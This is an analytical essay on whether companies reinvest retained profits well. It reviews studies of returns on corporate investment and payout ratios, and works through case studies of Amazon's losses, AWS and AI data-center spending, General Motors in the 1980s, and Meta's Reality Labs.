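In *The Corporate Cost of Capital and the Return on Corporate Investment*, Fama and French (1999) found that American nonfinancial companies invested profitably, on average, from 1950 to 1996. They calculated two internal rates of return. An internal rate of return is the yearly discount rate that makes the present value of the cash an investment produces equal to the amount invested.

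Fama and French calculated two returns. The first was the return to investors who bought the companies' shares and debt at their initial market value. Fama and French used this return, 5.95% a year after inflation, as an estimate of the cost of capital. The second was the return on what the companies had spent on their investments, which was 7.38%. If both rates lasted forever, each dollar invested would have created about $1.24 of value.

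The difference from Mueller and Reardon's result may come partly from the dates. The period from 1950 to 1996 includes the 1950s and early 1960s, when companies did unusually well, but Mueller and Reardon's sample starts in 1970. Holland and Myers calculated that investors in American companies outside finance, counting both shares and debt, earned an average of 18.9% a year after inflation from 1951 to 1955 and lost an average of 1.3% a year from 1971 to 1975.

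The average value created per retained dollar across all companies can also exceed $1 even if most companies fall short. Suppose ten companies each retain $100. Nine of them create $80 of value each and the tenth creates $600. Together they create $1,320 from $1,000, or $1.32 per dollar, though nine of the ten fail the one-dollar test. Someone who owns all ten does well, but someone who picks one at random will probably own a company that should have paid out its profit. This matters in practice because a few companies have produced much of the stock market's total gain.

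The 7.38% also combines investments made at different stages of a company's life. More recently, Morgan Stanley analysts examined companies that went public between 1990 and 2022. The gap between ROIC and the cost of capital was high when the companies listed and then narrowed until about the fifth year. The analysts had expected it to be low or negative at first and to grow as the companies matured. Owners who judge a company by its results at listing may therefore expect too much from the profits it retains later. But ROIC measures the return on all of a company's capital, so the narrowing doesn't by itself prove that the newest investments were bad.

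### When companies paid out more, earnings grew faster

In *Surprise! Higher Dividends = Higher Earnings Growth*, Arnott and Asness (2003) found that earnings for the American stock market as a whole grew more slowly after companies kept more of their profit. If companies reinvest well, earnings should grow faster.

They explained the usual expectation with a market that sells for 15 times earnings. If companies pay out half their earnings, the dividend is about 3.3% of the share price. If they pay out a quarter, it falls to about 1.7%. Earnings then have to grow about 1.7 percentage points faster each year for shareholders to earn the same return.

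To see whether this happened, Arnott and Asness compared the S&P 500's payout ratio (its dividends for the past year divided by its earnings) with the growth in its earnings per share over the next ten years, after inflation. They did this for every ten-year period starting between January 1946 and December 1991, and sorted the periods into four equal groups by payout ratio.

| Payout at the start | Average growth per year | Worst period | Best period |
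|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −0.4% | −3.4% | 3.2% |
| Second quarter | 1.3% | −2.4% | 5.7% |
| Third quarter | 2.7% | −1.1% | 6.6% |
| Highest quarter | 4.2% | 0.6% | 11.0% |

The worst ten-year period that started with payout in the highest quarter was still better than the average one that started with payout in the lowest quarter. In a regression, each additional 10 percentage points of payout was associated with about 2.5 percentage points more growth a year. The relationship was weaker but still positive in data from 1871 to 1945.

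One possible explanation is that managers waste retained money on building a bigger company. Another is that managers hate to cut dividends, so they pay generously only when they expect profits to hold up. In that case a high payout signals good prospects but doesn't cause them, and forcing a weak company to pay more would not make it grow faster.

Temporary falls in profit could also produce the pattern. Suppose companies earn $10 and pay $4 in dividends. In a recession their earnings fall to $5, but they keep the dividend at $4, so the payout rises from 40% to 80%. Earnings then double as they recover to $10, so high growth follows a year of high payout even though the dividend didn't cause it.

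Arnott and Asness tested this by adding the previous ten years' earnings growth to their regression and, separately, the ratio of current earnings to their 20-year average. Neither made much difference to the results for 1946–2001, but adding the ratio cut the estimated effect of payout by almost half in the 1871–1945 data. They acknowledged that the payout ratio may itself be a good measure of whether profits are temporarily low, so their tests don't rule out this explanation.

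Arnott and Asness tested the theory that managers waste money by looking at investment across the whole economy. Investment was high when companies retained more of their earnings, with a correlation of 0.66. High investment also came before slow growth in both earnings and the economy, as one would expect if companies were spending retained profits on poor projects. But once Arnott and Asness included the payout ratio in the earnings forecast, the level of investment added almost nothing. If wasteful investment were the main reason for the pattern, it should probably have kept more of its predictive power.

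Share repurchases could also complicate the results, because the dividend figures leave them out. They became common only after 1980, so Arnott and Asness compared 1946–79 with 1980–2001, this time using growth over five years. The relationship was almost the same in both periods.

A more serious limitation is that the study has few separate observations. It calculated a result for each month, but the 55 years after 1946 contain only about five ten-year periods that don't overlap. The index also changes as new companies replace old ones, so the companies whose earnings grew weren't always the ones that had paid or retained the money. The study gives good reason to doubt that fast growth follows a low payout, but it doesn't measure what any company earned on the profit it kept.

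### From an average to a single company

The retained earnings shown in a company's accounts are an unreliable figure for an owner to compare with its market value when applying these results. *Book-to-market, retained earnings, and earnings in the cross section of stock returns* (Ball, Gerakos and colleagues, 2016) notes that Microsoft reported retained earnings of minus $29.46 billion in June 2007, mainly because it had bought back shares at high prices and reissued them for much less to employees who held stock options. This reduced the running total even though the company had made large profits.

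Using American data from 1963 to 2015, Ball and colleagues found that shares in companies with high retained earnings relative to market value went on to earn higher returns on average, except among the smallest companies. The companies whose shares did better may have looked as if they had failed the one-dollar test, because they had little market value for each dollar they had kept.

This doesn't mean the companies were right to keep the money. When the researchers split retained earnings into past profits and past dividends, only the profits predicted returns. The shares were probably cheap relative to the profits the companies could produce. A low price can thus hurt a company's current owners while giving new buyers an opportunity, whether or not the company invested well.

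The averages are most useful as a starting point. An owner has more reason to question retained profit if a company never has to raise money from outside, publishes poor accounts, or has managers who cannot be removed. In Europe, Gugler and colleagues found another warning sign in companies that sit low in a chain of firms that own one another. The predicted ratio was 0.34 for companies that were low in such a chain, belonged to a group whose members held shares in each other, and had a main shareholder with a larger share of the votes than of the profits. It was 0.80 for companies with none of these features.

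But even a reliable average is little help in judging whether one company is above or below it, because market values vary so much for other reasons. Companies in the 61-country study invested, on average, an amount equal to 15.6% of their market value each year. If each dollar created only 59 cents of value, as in the French group, market value would grow about 6.4 percentage points less per year than if each dollar created a full dollar. The standard deviation of yearly growth, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, was 47 points. Investment and the other factors in the study explained only about a quarter of the variation, so the standard deviation of the unexplained part was around 41 points.

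Averaging over more years reduces the effect of these swings, but slowly. With swings of 41 points, the typical error in a company's average growth would take about 40 years to fall to 6.4 points, the shortfall the owner is trying to detect. The sample includes many small companies with volatile shares, so a large, steady company would need fewer years. For most others, the managers who retained the money would have retired before an owner could tell from the share price alone whether they had invested it well.

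## Amazon, which paid no dividend and made its owners rich

In Amazon's shareholder letter for 2020, founder Jeff Bezos estimated that the company had created $1.6 trillion of wealth for its shareholders. Amazon had never paid a dividend, and for years it had hardly any retained earnings. A shareholder who applied the one-dollar test over those years would have got a negative result, later an enormous one, and also a high score for a period when the share price collapsed.

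### The 1997 letter and the years of losses

Amazon began as an online bookshop and first sold shares to the public in May 1997. Its *2001 Annual Report* reprints Bezos's first letter to shareholders, in which he said he would invest for long-term market leadership and pay less attention to short-term profits or Wall Street's reactions. If he had to choose between better-looking accounts and a higher present value of future cash flows, he wrote, "we'll take the cash flows." He put growth first for the time being because he thought the business could work only at a large scale. He also promised to measure the results of each program, drop those that didn't earn acceptable returns, and spend more on the best.

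John Burr Williams and Buffett used the present value of future cash as their standard. But Bezos said Amazon would first measure itself by growth in customers and sales, repeat purchases and the strength of its brand. None of these measures shows whether growth is worth what it costs, so managers who wanted a bigger company for its own sake could choose them too.

| Year | Sales | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
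| 1997 | $148 million | $31 million |
| 1998 | $610 million | $125 million |
| 1999 | $1,640 million | $720 million |
| 2000 | $2,762 million | $1,411 million |
| 2001 | $3,122 million | $567 million |

Amazon's sales in 2001 were 21 times those of 1997, but it had lost $2.85 billion over the five years. Including small earlier losses, its retained earnings at the end of 2001 were minus $2.86 billion, according to a quarterly filing (Amazon, 2002). Lenders and buyers of new shares had supplied the money. Long-term debt had reached $2.16 billion, and book value was minus $1.44 billion.

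Amazon's shares sold for as much as $91.50 in the first quarter of 2000 and as little as $5.97 in the third quarter of 2001, a fall of 93%. Some holders of its shares and bonds sued, alleging that the company had misled them about its business and prospects, and Amazon denied the allegations.

By then Amazon had turned to lowering its costs. Bezos wrote that it had spent just under two years working on almost nothing else, and in January 2001 it closed a warehouse in Georgia and a customer service center in Seattle. Free cash flow rose from minus $170 million in 2001 to $135 million in 2002, according to a letter by Bezos.

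In his letter for 2001, Bezos also explained that a share of stock is a share of a company's future cash flows, so owners valuing Amazon needed to estimate both those cash flows and the future number of shares. Amazon paid its employees partly in stock options, and he aimed to limit the resulting growth in the share count to an average of 3% a year for five years. At that rate, someone who owned 1% of Amazon at the start would own about 0.86% at the end. Dividing total market value by retained profit does not account for this dilution.

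### The growth of AWS, and the missing payouts

Amazon Web Services, or AWS, rents out computing power and storage. Andy Jassy, Bezos's successor as chief executive, wrote in Amazon's letter for 2025 that AWS sales were running at only $58 million a year three years after its commercial launch. AWS needed more equipment as it grew, which reduced free cash flow. At a planning meeting in 2014, one senior leader asked colleagues to explain again why Amazon was in this business. AWS had sales of $4.6 billion that year, about 5% of the company's total, according to Amazon's letter for 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, it produced 23% of the company's sales and 63% of its operating profit, based on figures from Amazon (2026).

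Bezos wrote in his 2020 letter that AWS, the Prime membership program and the marketplace for other sellers were not yet ideas in 1997. Amazon's losses in the 1990s funded a retail business and gave the company the chance to find something better. Most of Amazon's value in 2026 also depended on money it invested later, so the early losses can't be credited with all of it. Some other companies made similar promises, kept their profits and failed.

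Amazon also had failures. After reviewing its businesses, it told shareholders in a letter that it had closed several, including its bookstores, a fabric business and a health service called Amazon Care. The closures are consistent with its 1997 promise to drop programs that earned too little. They don't show how much money Amazon lost on these businesses before closing them, and the three segments for which it reports operating profit (AWS, North America and International) are too broad to show those losses.

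The owners received almost no cash from the company during this period. Amazon wrote in its 2001 report that it had never declared or paid a cash dividend and intended to retain all future earnings. The terms of one of its bond issues also restricted dividends. Amazon has still never paid a cash dividend, and its financing cash flows in 2024 and 2025 consisted of borrowing and payments on debts and leases, with nothing for dividends or share repurchases.

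Amazon has repurchased some shares. According to balance sheets on edgar.tools, a site that presents company filings, the repurchased shares it held at the end of 2025 had cost $7.8 billion, of which it spent $6 billion in 2022. That was about three cents for each dollar of its $250.5 billion in retained earnings. The repurchases were good value, since the shares, about 515 million of them, cost an average of roughly $15 each after adjusting for share splits. But Amazon kept issuing shares to employees, and the number outstanding rose by 138 million in 2025 alone. An owner who wanted a meaningful amount of cash had to sell shares.

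### The test at four dates

The table compares Amazon's market value with its retained earnings at four dates. It counts all of the market value as a gain, because Amazon started at zero, and skips the usual step of subtracting money raised from new shares. That step matters in 2001, when shareholders had paid in about $1.5 billion, but makes little difference in 2026, when the figure was about $140 billion.

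| Date | Retained earnings | Market value | Value per dollar retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2001 | −$2.86 billion | $2.2–4.6 billion | −$0.78 to −$1.60 |
| End of 2010 | about $1.2 billion | about $74 billion | about $64 |
| End of 2020 | about $51 billion | about $1.6 trillion | about $32 |
| 29 October 2026 | $251 billion at the end of 2025 | $2.62 trillion | about $10 |

The 2001 range uses the lowest and highest share prices of the fourth quarter. The figures for 2010 and 2020 are estimates. eInvesting for Beginners, an investors' website, counts $50.7 billion of profit from 2010 to 2020, and the table assumes that profits in 2002–09 roughly cancelled the earlier losses. The 2020 market value is Bezos's figure of $1.6 trillion, and the 2010 value is worked back from it using the site's figure of 36% annual growth in the share price.

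The latest market value is the 10.757 billion shares reported in Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) multiplied by a price of $243.79, shown alongside StockStory's *Amazon (NASDAQ:AMZN) posts Q3 2026 sales in line with estimates* (2026). Adding the profit Amazon kept in 2026 would lower the last ratio somewhat.

The 2001 ratio is negative and makes no sense as a test result, because a bigger loss would have brought it closer to zero, as if Amazon had improved. In 2010 the running total contained little more than one year's profit, so the ratio of $64 is just what investors paid per dollar of that year's profit. The ratio later fell to $10 mostly because the running total had become large enough to be a useful denominator, so the fall doesn't show that Amazon wasted its later profits.

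Measuring between dates should help, since Buffett first applied the test that way. Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2000) lists 349.5 million shares. At the highest price of early 2000, the company was worth about $32 billion.

| Period | Profit retained | Change in market value | Change per dollar retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2000 to end of 2001 | −$2.0 billion | −$27 billion | $14 |
| End of 2001 to end of 2010 | $4 billion | about +$70 billion | about $18 |
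| End of 2010 to end of 2020 | about $50 billion | about +$1.5 trillion | about $31 |
| End of 2020 to October 2026 | about $200 billion | about +$1.0 trillion | about $5 |

The $14 in the first row looks excellent but means nothing, because it divides one loss by another.

The last row passes the test, but some owners did less well than it suggests. Market value grew by about 9% a year from the end of 2020 to October 2026, and the value of each share grew a little more slowly because Amazon issued new shares. Someone who bought at the end of 2020 and required 10% a year therefore earned less than that, even though each retained dollar came with about $5 of extra market value. That buyer had paid about 75 times yearly profit. By October 2026 the shares sold for about 34 times 2025 profit, because profit had grown much faster than market value.

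Investors who bought Amazon at its 2000 high of $91.50 a share had lost at least 87% of their money by the end of 2001. Amazon later split each share into 20, so they had paid the equivalent of about $4.58 for a share that sold for $243.79 in October 2026. Those who held on until then, for more than 26 years, earned about 16% a year.

### Spending that never reached retained earnings

The ratio is unreliable for Amazon because retained earnings omit much of what the company reinvested. Suppose an online shop takes in $100 more than it needs to run its existing business. If it spends the $100 on a warehouse, it reports a profit of $100, before depreciation, and retains it. If it spends the money on engineers to write software for a new service, it reports no profit and retains nothing. If each project is worth $150, the warehouse has a ratio of 1.5, while the software produces $150 of value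 from zero retained profit.

The owners gave up $100 in both cases, because the shop could have paid it to them. But accountants treat the engineers' pay as a running cost, as they do most research. Amazon spent heavily in this way on software, advertising and new services, and it also gave up some profit by cutting prices. In July 2001 it began selling books over $20 at 30% off. Bezos described a loop in which lower prices increase sales, higher sales reduce the fixed cost per sale, and the savings pay for further price cuts. A price cut intended to win customers for years is partly an investment, but accountants record it only as lower revenue.

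Amazon's suppliers also financed some of its growth. The company tries to sell goods and collect from customers before it has to pay its suppliers. In 2001 it sold and replaced its stock 16 times, so an item spent about 23 days in the warehouse on average. If a supplier allows 45 days to pay, Amazon can use the customer's money for about three weeks. This funding grows with sales and doesn't appear in retained earnings.

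These gaps make a company like Amazon look as if it created enormous value from almost nothing. They would also hide waste. If the software in the example had been worth only $20, the shop would still have retained no profit, so the test would not have counted any dollar as failed.

By 2025 the figures also differed in the other direction. Retained earnings rose by $77.7 billion that year, but free cash flow was only $11 billion, because Amazon had spent so much on data centers and other equipment. Some of its profit also came from increases in the estimated value of its investments, which add to retained earnings without giving managers any money to spend. In the third quarter of 2025 alone, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its investments in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models.

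### A wider count of what went in

A wider measure has to count some running costs as investment, and how much to count is a judgment. From 1997 to 2001, Amazon spent $3.93 billion on operating expenses, excluding the cost of goods sold but including advertising, software and warehouse staff. The next table uses three assumptions about how much of this spending was meant to pay off in later years. Counting a cost as investment adds the same amount to past profit, so retained earnings rise as well.

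| Share counted as investment | Amount invested | Adjusted retained earnings | Market value per dollar retained | Business value per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.97 billion | −$0.90 billion | −$2.51 to −$5.10 | $1.73–2.91 |
| 75% | $2.95 billion | $0.09 billion | $26–52 | $1.15–1.94 |
| 100% | $3.93 billion | $1.07 billion | $2.10–4.27 | $0.87–1.46 |

The fourth column applies the one-dollar test to corrected profits. The test is still useless for a company this young, because changing the assumption from 50% to 75% moves the result from a meaningless negative number to a pass by a wide margin.

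The last column divides the value of the whole business by the amount invested, whoever supplied the money. Business value is market value plus long-term debt, minus cash and securities, which came to between $3.4 billion and $5.7 billion at the end of 2001. On this measure Amazon probably passed even after its shares had collapsed, unless nearly all its running costs were investments and the lower share price was right.

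The calculation needs several generous assumptions. It values the debt at the full amount Amazon owed, though lenders in 2001 had reason to doubt full repayment. It also leaves out spending on equipment and acquisitions, and the return that owners and lenders could have earned elsewhere over the five years. Stricter assumptions could easily push the result below a dollar, so an owner at the end of 2001 would have had to call the result uncertain.

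The answer is much clearer for the following decade. eInvesting for Beginners calculates that Amazon's total debt and equity grew by $152.6 billion between 2010 and 2020, three times the $50.7 billion it earned. Its market value rose by about $1.5 trillion, which is about $10 for each dollar of added capital and $31 for each dollar of retained profit.

The $152.6 billion leaves out most of what Amazon invested through running costs. If Amazon had invested another four dollars that way for every dollar of capital it added, its total investment would be $763 billion, and each dollar would still have come with $2 of market value. The ratio would drop to one only if Amazon had invested about ten times the capital it added. Re-rating doesn't change the conclusion either, since investors paid about 64 times yearly profit in 2010 and 75 times in 2020.

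The accounts give a much lower estimate. Yearly profit rose by $20.1 billion over the decade, which is 13.2% of the added capital. If owners required 10%, a dollar that earned 13.2% forever would be worth $1.32, far less than the $10 implied by the share price. Investors were betting that profit would keep growing, partly because the spending that held it down would eventually increase it. So far they have been largely right. Profit rose from $21.3 billion in 2020 to $77.7 billion in 2025, though the 2025 figure includes the gains on Anthropic.

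eInvesting for Beginners also multiplies the 13.2% return by Amazon's reinvestment rate of about 300% and gets 39.75% a year, close to the actual 36% growth in the share price. The match is weaker evidence than it seems. The return is added profit divided by added capital, and the reinvestment rate is added capital divided by total profit. When the two are multiplied, the capital cancels out. The result would be the same if Amazon had needed ten times as much capital to produce the same profit.

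### The bet on AI data centers

In 2026 Amazon's spending has exceeded the cash from its operations. Over the twelve months to September, operations brought in $168.3 billion, 29% more than a year earlier. But Amazon spent so heavily on property and equipment, mainly for AI, that free cash flow fell to minus $42.4 billion, from $14.8 billion over the previous twelve months.

In February, Amazon said it expected to invest about $200 billion in 2026 and earn a strong long-term return on the capital. In July it raised the plan to $220 billion, compared with $128 billion spent in 2025. Jassy gave higher memory chip prices as the main reason, according to *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Paying more for the same chips adds no computing power, so it lowers the return unless Amazon can charge its customers more.

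Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading after its October results, even though AWS sales rose 39.3% to $46 billion in the third quarter, the fastest growth in nearly five years. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, attributes the fall to investors' focus on the company's core operations and their worry about how quickly it was using up cash. At a market value of $2.62 trillion, a 7% fall is about $184 billion, more than all the profit Amazon retained in 2024 and 2025 together.

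Jassy attributes the negative cash flow mainly to timing. Amazon has to pay for land, buildings, power and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for them. It expects data centers to last more than 30 years and chips to last five or six. While spending grows faster than sales, it reduces free cash flow, even if every data center is a good investment. He wrote that Amazon went through the same cycle during the first wave of AWS growth and liked the results.

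The argument is sound but incomplete. Suppose a company builds data centers that cost $100 each and return cash for six years, starting the year after it pays for them. The company doubles its spending each year and then stops. In the good case, each data center returns $25 a year, or $150 in total, which is a yearly return of about 13%. In the bad case, each returns $15 a year, or $90 in total, which is $10 less than it cost.

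| Year | Spending | Free cash flow, good case | Free cash flow, bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | −$100 | −$100 |
| 2 | $200 | −$175 | −$185 |
| 3 | $400 | −$325 | −$355 |
| 4 | $0 | +$175 | +$105 |

Negative free cash flow therefore doesn't prove that a company is either wasting money or investing it well, because the two cases look almost the same for the first three years.

Jassy's evidence that Amazon is in the good case is largely customer demand. In the shareholder letter for 2025, he said customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the AWS capacity Amazon was paying for in 2026, and that OpenAI alone had committed more than $100 billion. By October, AWS had $578 billion in signed but unfulfilled orders, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's investor call. Jassy also expected Amazon's own AI chips to save it tens of billions of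 dollars a year in capital spending. He projected that AWS sales would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and pass $1 trillion a year within five to ten years.

The latest profits support him. AWS's operating profit rose from $11.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.8 billion a year later, an increase that would come to about $26 billion over a full year. Even if AWS had received all of the $128 billion that Amazon spent on property and equipment in 2025, that would be a 20% return before tax. AWS received only part of the money, and some of that replaced old equipment. On the other hand, some of the extra profit came from capacity that Amazon had paid for before 2025, and hardly any of the 2026 spending had yet been deducted from profit as depreciation.

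Doubters can point to Amazon's reliance on orders from AI companies. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, and Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, according to *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026). If the order total includes all of the Anthropic and OpenAI commitments, those two companies account for more than a third of it. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the computers, but Amazon will collect only if Anthropic can pay, and Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to its suppliers of computing power. To the extent that Anthropic pays Amazon with money Amazon invested in it, AWS's sales overstate what outside customers are willing to pay.

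The rest of the company's results were less reassuring to investors. Advertising sales grew 12%, less than analysts had expected, and Amazon's forecast for operating profit in the holiday quarter was also below their estimates. AI may even threaten advertising sales. Herrera reports that Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant from its store in September because people who shop through an assistant don't see the ads that bring in much of Amazon's profit.

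Another risk is that better chips could make Amazon's current ones obsolete after three years instead of five or six. If so, the profits it reports in the meantime are too high. Jassy told shareholders that a company pursuing such an opportunity may invest a little more than it needs to, which he considered better than missing most of the gain.

### Figures that would settle it

Management expects most of the AWS equipment that Amazon buys in 2026 to earn its money in 2027 and 2028, so owners can first test that forecast fairly in the 2028 accounts.

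| Figure | What management's case requires | What would support the doubters |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's yearly pace of sales in late 2028 | About $360 billion, up from $184 billion | Much less, with unused capacity |
| Added yearly operating profit from the 2026 spending, after tax and depreciation | At least $22 billion, if the required return is 10% | Less, or large write-offs of chips |
| Free cash flow once capital spending stops rising | Clearly positive | Still negative or close to zero |
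| Payments from AI companies | Paid from their own customers' money | Dependent on new investment from Amazon |

The second row is the most important because it compares what the money earned with what the owners could have earned elsewhere. AWS could reach its sales target and still fail this test if competition forced it to cut prices or if memory chips stayed expensive. Outsiders can only estimate the figure, since Amazon does not publish the profit from each year's spending. They could compare the rise in AWS's operating profit with AWS's share of the $220 billion, after removing the effect of any changes in how long Amazon assumes its chips will last.

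Free cash flow is harder to manipulate, but Amazon can delay that test by continuing to raise its spending. It already plans to spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026, and it will have spent most of that money before owners can see what the 2026 data centers earned.

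## Telling sound from wasteful reinvestment before the results are in

Amazon's early losses look like good investments now because the company went on to succeed. An owner deciding whether another company should keep this year's profit can't yet know whether that company will succeed.

### How rare an Amazon is

Bessembinder (2026), in *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, compared what shareholders in 29,081 listed American companies gained from 1926 to 2025 with what they would have earned on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. Shareholders as a whole gained $91 trillion more than they would have on Treasury bills, but in most companies they did worse.

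| Number of companies | Share of the total | Combined gain over Treasury bills |
|---|---|---|
| 17,197 | 59.1% | −$10.7 trillion |
| 10,802 | 37.1% | +$10.7 trillion |
| 1,082 | 3.7% | +$91.0 trillion |

46 companies, or about one in 630, produced half of the $91 trillion. Amazon was one of the top five, along with Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, and those five produced more than a fifth of it. The gains have become more concentrated. From 1926 to 2016, 89 companies produced half of the total.

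Sound reinvestment is more common than these figures may suggest. Counting gains in dollars favors very large companies, and a small brewery could invest every retained dollar well for decades without coming near the top 46. About 41% of the companies beat Treasury bills, but fewer would have met a realistic required return, because shareholders usually want a higher return for taking more risk. The study also includes companies that paid generous dividends, so it doesn't show how often retained money was well spent.

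Bessembinder warns that identifying the winners afterwards is very different from identifying them in advance (quoted in Morrow, 2026, *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market*).

### Eight winners that passed the test

William Thorndike's book *The Outsiders* profiles eight chief executives, including Buffett, Henry Singleton of the conglomerate Teledyne, Katharine Graham of the Washington Post Company and John Malone of the cable company TCI. The book's appendix applies the one-dollar test to each executive's whole tenure, and all eight passed easily. According to Stanford's business school, $10,000 invested with each of them would on average have grown to more than $1.5 million in 25 years, or about 22% a year.

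Thorndike chose them for their past results. He told Mind Tools, a training website, that each one had to outperform the S&P 500 by more than Jack Welch had, who beat the index 3.3 times over in 20 years at General Electric.

Choosing companies this way almost guarantees that they will pass the test, because high returns to owners usually mean a large gain in market value for each dollar retained. A company whose owners make 20% a year can fail only if its shares sell for less than five times earnings.

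The eight scores therefore add little to what Thorndike already knew when he picked the companies. They can't show an owner how many other chief executives managed their companies the same way and failed, because that requires a sample that includes failures.

### What General Motors got for $67 billion

Jensen, the economist who applied agency costs to free cash flow in a 1986 article, ranked 432 large companies in *The Modern Industrial Revolution* (1993) by what they had gained from their investments between 1980 and 1990. General Motors came last. Over those eleven years, it spent $42.7 billion on research, and its spending on plants and equipment exceeded depreciation by $24.5 billion. At the end of 1990, its shares were worth a total of $26.2 billion.

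Jensen estimated how much better off the owners would have been if General Motors had put this $67.2 billion into investments of similar risk earning 10% a year. The estimate depends on what would have happened to the car business without the spending, so he tried three assumptions.

| If General Motors had not spent the money | Result compared with earning 10% |
|---|---|
| Its shares would have kept their original value | −$115.2 billion |
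| It would have paid its owners the same cash until 1990 and then been worthless | −$100.7 billion |
| Its shares would have kept their original value, but it would have had no cash to pay its owners along the way | −$90.0 billion |

Jensen preferred the second assumption, which credits the spending with everything General Motors was worth at the end. A low share price in December 1990 can't explain the result. If the shares had been worth twice as much, the shortfall would still have been about $75 billion.

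Using 10% probably made the companies look better than they were, since interest rates were much higher in the early 1980s. The sample also left out companies that failed, and share prices rose unusually fast during the decade. Even with these advantages, more than a quarter of the companies fell short of the benchmark. The median company did slightly better than the benchmark, with a gain of $200 million, so General Motors was an extreme case.

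An owner could have seen some of this coming. By the end of 1985, General Motors had already spent about $30 billion of the $67 billion, while Toyota and Honda together had a market value of $21.5 billion that year. The comparison gave owners good reason to ask what General Motors was getting for its money. It doesn't prove that buying the two companies would have been wise, since by Jensen's measure Honda fell $3.4 billion short over the period. The board did not remove the chief executive until 1992, after the company had reported losses of $6.5 billion for 1990 and 1991.

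The ranking also includes two of Thorndike's companies. TCI came 28th, with a gain of $9 billion over the benchmark. General Dynamics came 404th, with a shortfall of $3 billion. It succeeded only after William Anders took over in September 1991 and adjusted it to a shrinking defense industry. An owner who judged it by its record in 1990 would have missed this change.

### Reality Labs, a $100 billion bet inside a profitable company

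Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has spent years developing virtual reality headsets and smart glasses in its Reality Labs division. The table combines annual results from Meta (2022, 2024, 2026) with later figures from Meta's half-year results (2026) and *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the third quarter.

| Year | Reality Labs sales | Reality Labs operating loss | Operating profit from Meta's apps |
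|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $28.5 billion |
| 2020 | $1.1 billion | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
| 2021 | $2.3 billion | $10.2 billion | $56.9 billion |
| 2022 | $2.2 billion | $13.7 billion | $42.7 billion |
| 2023 | $1.9 billion | $16.1 billion | $62.9 billion |
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $17.7 billion | $87.1 billion |
| 2025 | $2.2 billion | $19.2 billion | $102.5 billion |
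| January–September 2026 | $1.3 billion | $12.8 billion | $67.4 billion |

The losses add up to about $101 billion. As with much of Amazon's early investment, almost none of this would count as retained in a one-dollar test. The growth of the apps business would also hide the losses, since Meta's total operating profit more than tripled between 2019 and 2025 even though Reality Labs lost more each year.

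Jensen's 10% benchmark gives a rough idea of what the division would have to be worth. If Meta had invested the same money at 10% a year, it would have had about $137 billion by the end of September 2026. The losses reduced Meta's tax bill, which lowers the figure to about $117 billion at a tax rate of 15%. To be worth that much to owners who require 10%, Reality Labs, which had sales of $2.2 billion in 2025, would have to start earning nearly $12 billion a year after tax immediately and keep doing so forever.

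Meta's spending on Reality Labs could still pay off. According to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told analysts in October 2026 that the division was "trending towards profitability." He hopes to build its glasses and other wearable devices around Meta's AI model, and some of the research may help the company's other products. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings*, however, called Reality Labs a misallocation of capital.

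Meta returned cash to its owners in the meantime, spending about $149 billion on share repurchases from 2021 to 2025 and starting a dividend in 2024. In the first half of 2026, however, it repurchased no shares and paid out only $2.7 billion of its $42.6 billion profit, as it spent heavily on data centers. Its owners now depend more on how well managers invest.

### Signs an owner can check early

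Profits from older projects are probably the best early evidence if the new projects are similar, which is the main reason to follow each year's spending separately. The older projects at Meta's Reality Labs had produced little. The division's sales were slightly lower in 2025 than in 2021, although it had lost another $67 billion in between. An owner could have noticed the problem in early 2024, when Meta reported that the division's sales had fallen for two years in a row while its losses kept growing. Amazon's cloud business also puzzled people for years, but its sales were growing quickly.

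Meta's apps, on the other hand, were earning more than ever, which showed only that Meta was good at running apps. Even a long record in the same business can mislead if demand changes. Jensen gives the example of tire makers. When drivers switched to radial tires, which last three to five times as long as the older kind, the world needed about two-thirds less capacity to make tires, but managers left it to their competitors to shrink. GenCorp, the maker of General Tires, closed an old plant in Texas but spent more on research, new products and marketing. It later sold the tire business for about $625 million under pressure from a takeover attempt. Jensen thinks companies find it especially hard to shrink after a long period of growth and high profits, so a good record can make waste more likely.

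Results by division show an owner where the money is going. Until Meta first published separate figures for Reality Labs in February 2022, outsiders could see only the total for the whole company. By then, the division had lost $21 billion in three years. It has lost about $80 billion more since the period covered by that first report, so publishing the losses did not stop them. Zuckerberg holds more than half of the votes, so other shareholders can't replace him. Directors may also know too little to object, because, as Jensen notes, the chief executive almost always decides what information the board receives. Disclosure is therefore useful mainly to owners who can sell their shares or outvote the managers.

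A target set in advance is a stronger sign of sound reinvestment if it states a return on the money, a date, and what the company will do if it misses. Companies often publish weaker targets. In January 2026, Meta forecast that Reality Labs would lose about as much as in 2025, and in October it narrowed the forecast to $18–19 billion. It expects the loss to fall to about $15 billion in 2027. Meta could meet both forecasts by controlling costs, without selling more headsets. The forecasts are therefore useful as budgets, but an owner can't use them to judge whether the investment is working. Amazon's 1997 promise to drop programs that didn't earn acceptable returns came closer to the stronger kind of target, though it didn't say what return was acceptable.

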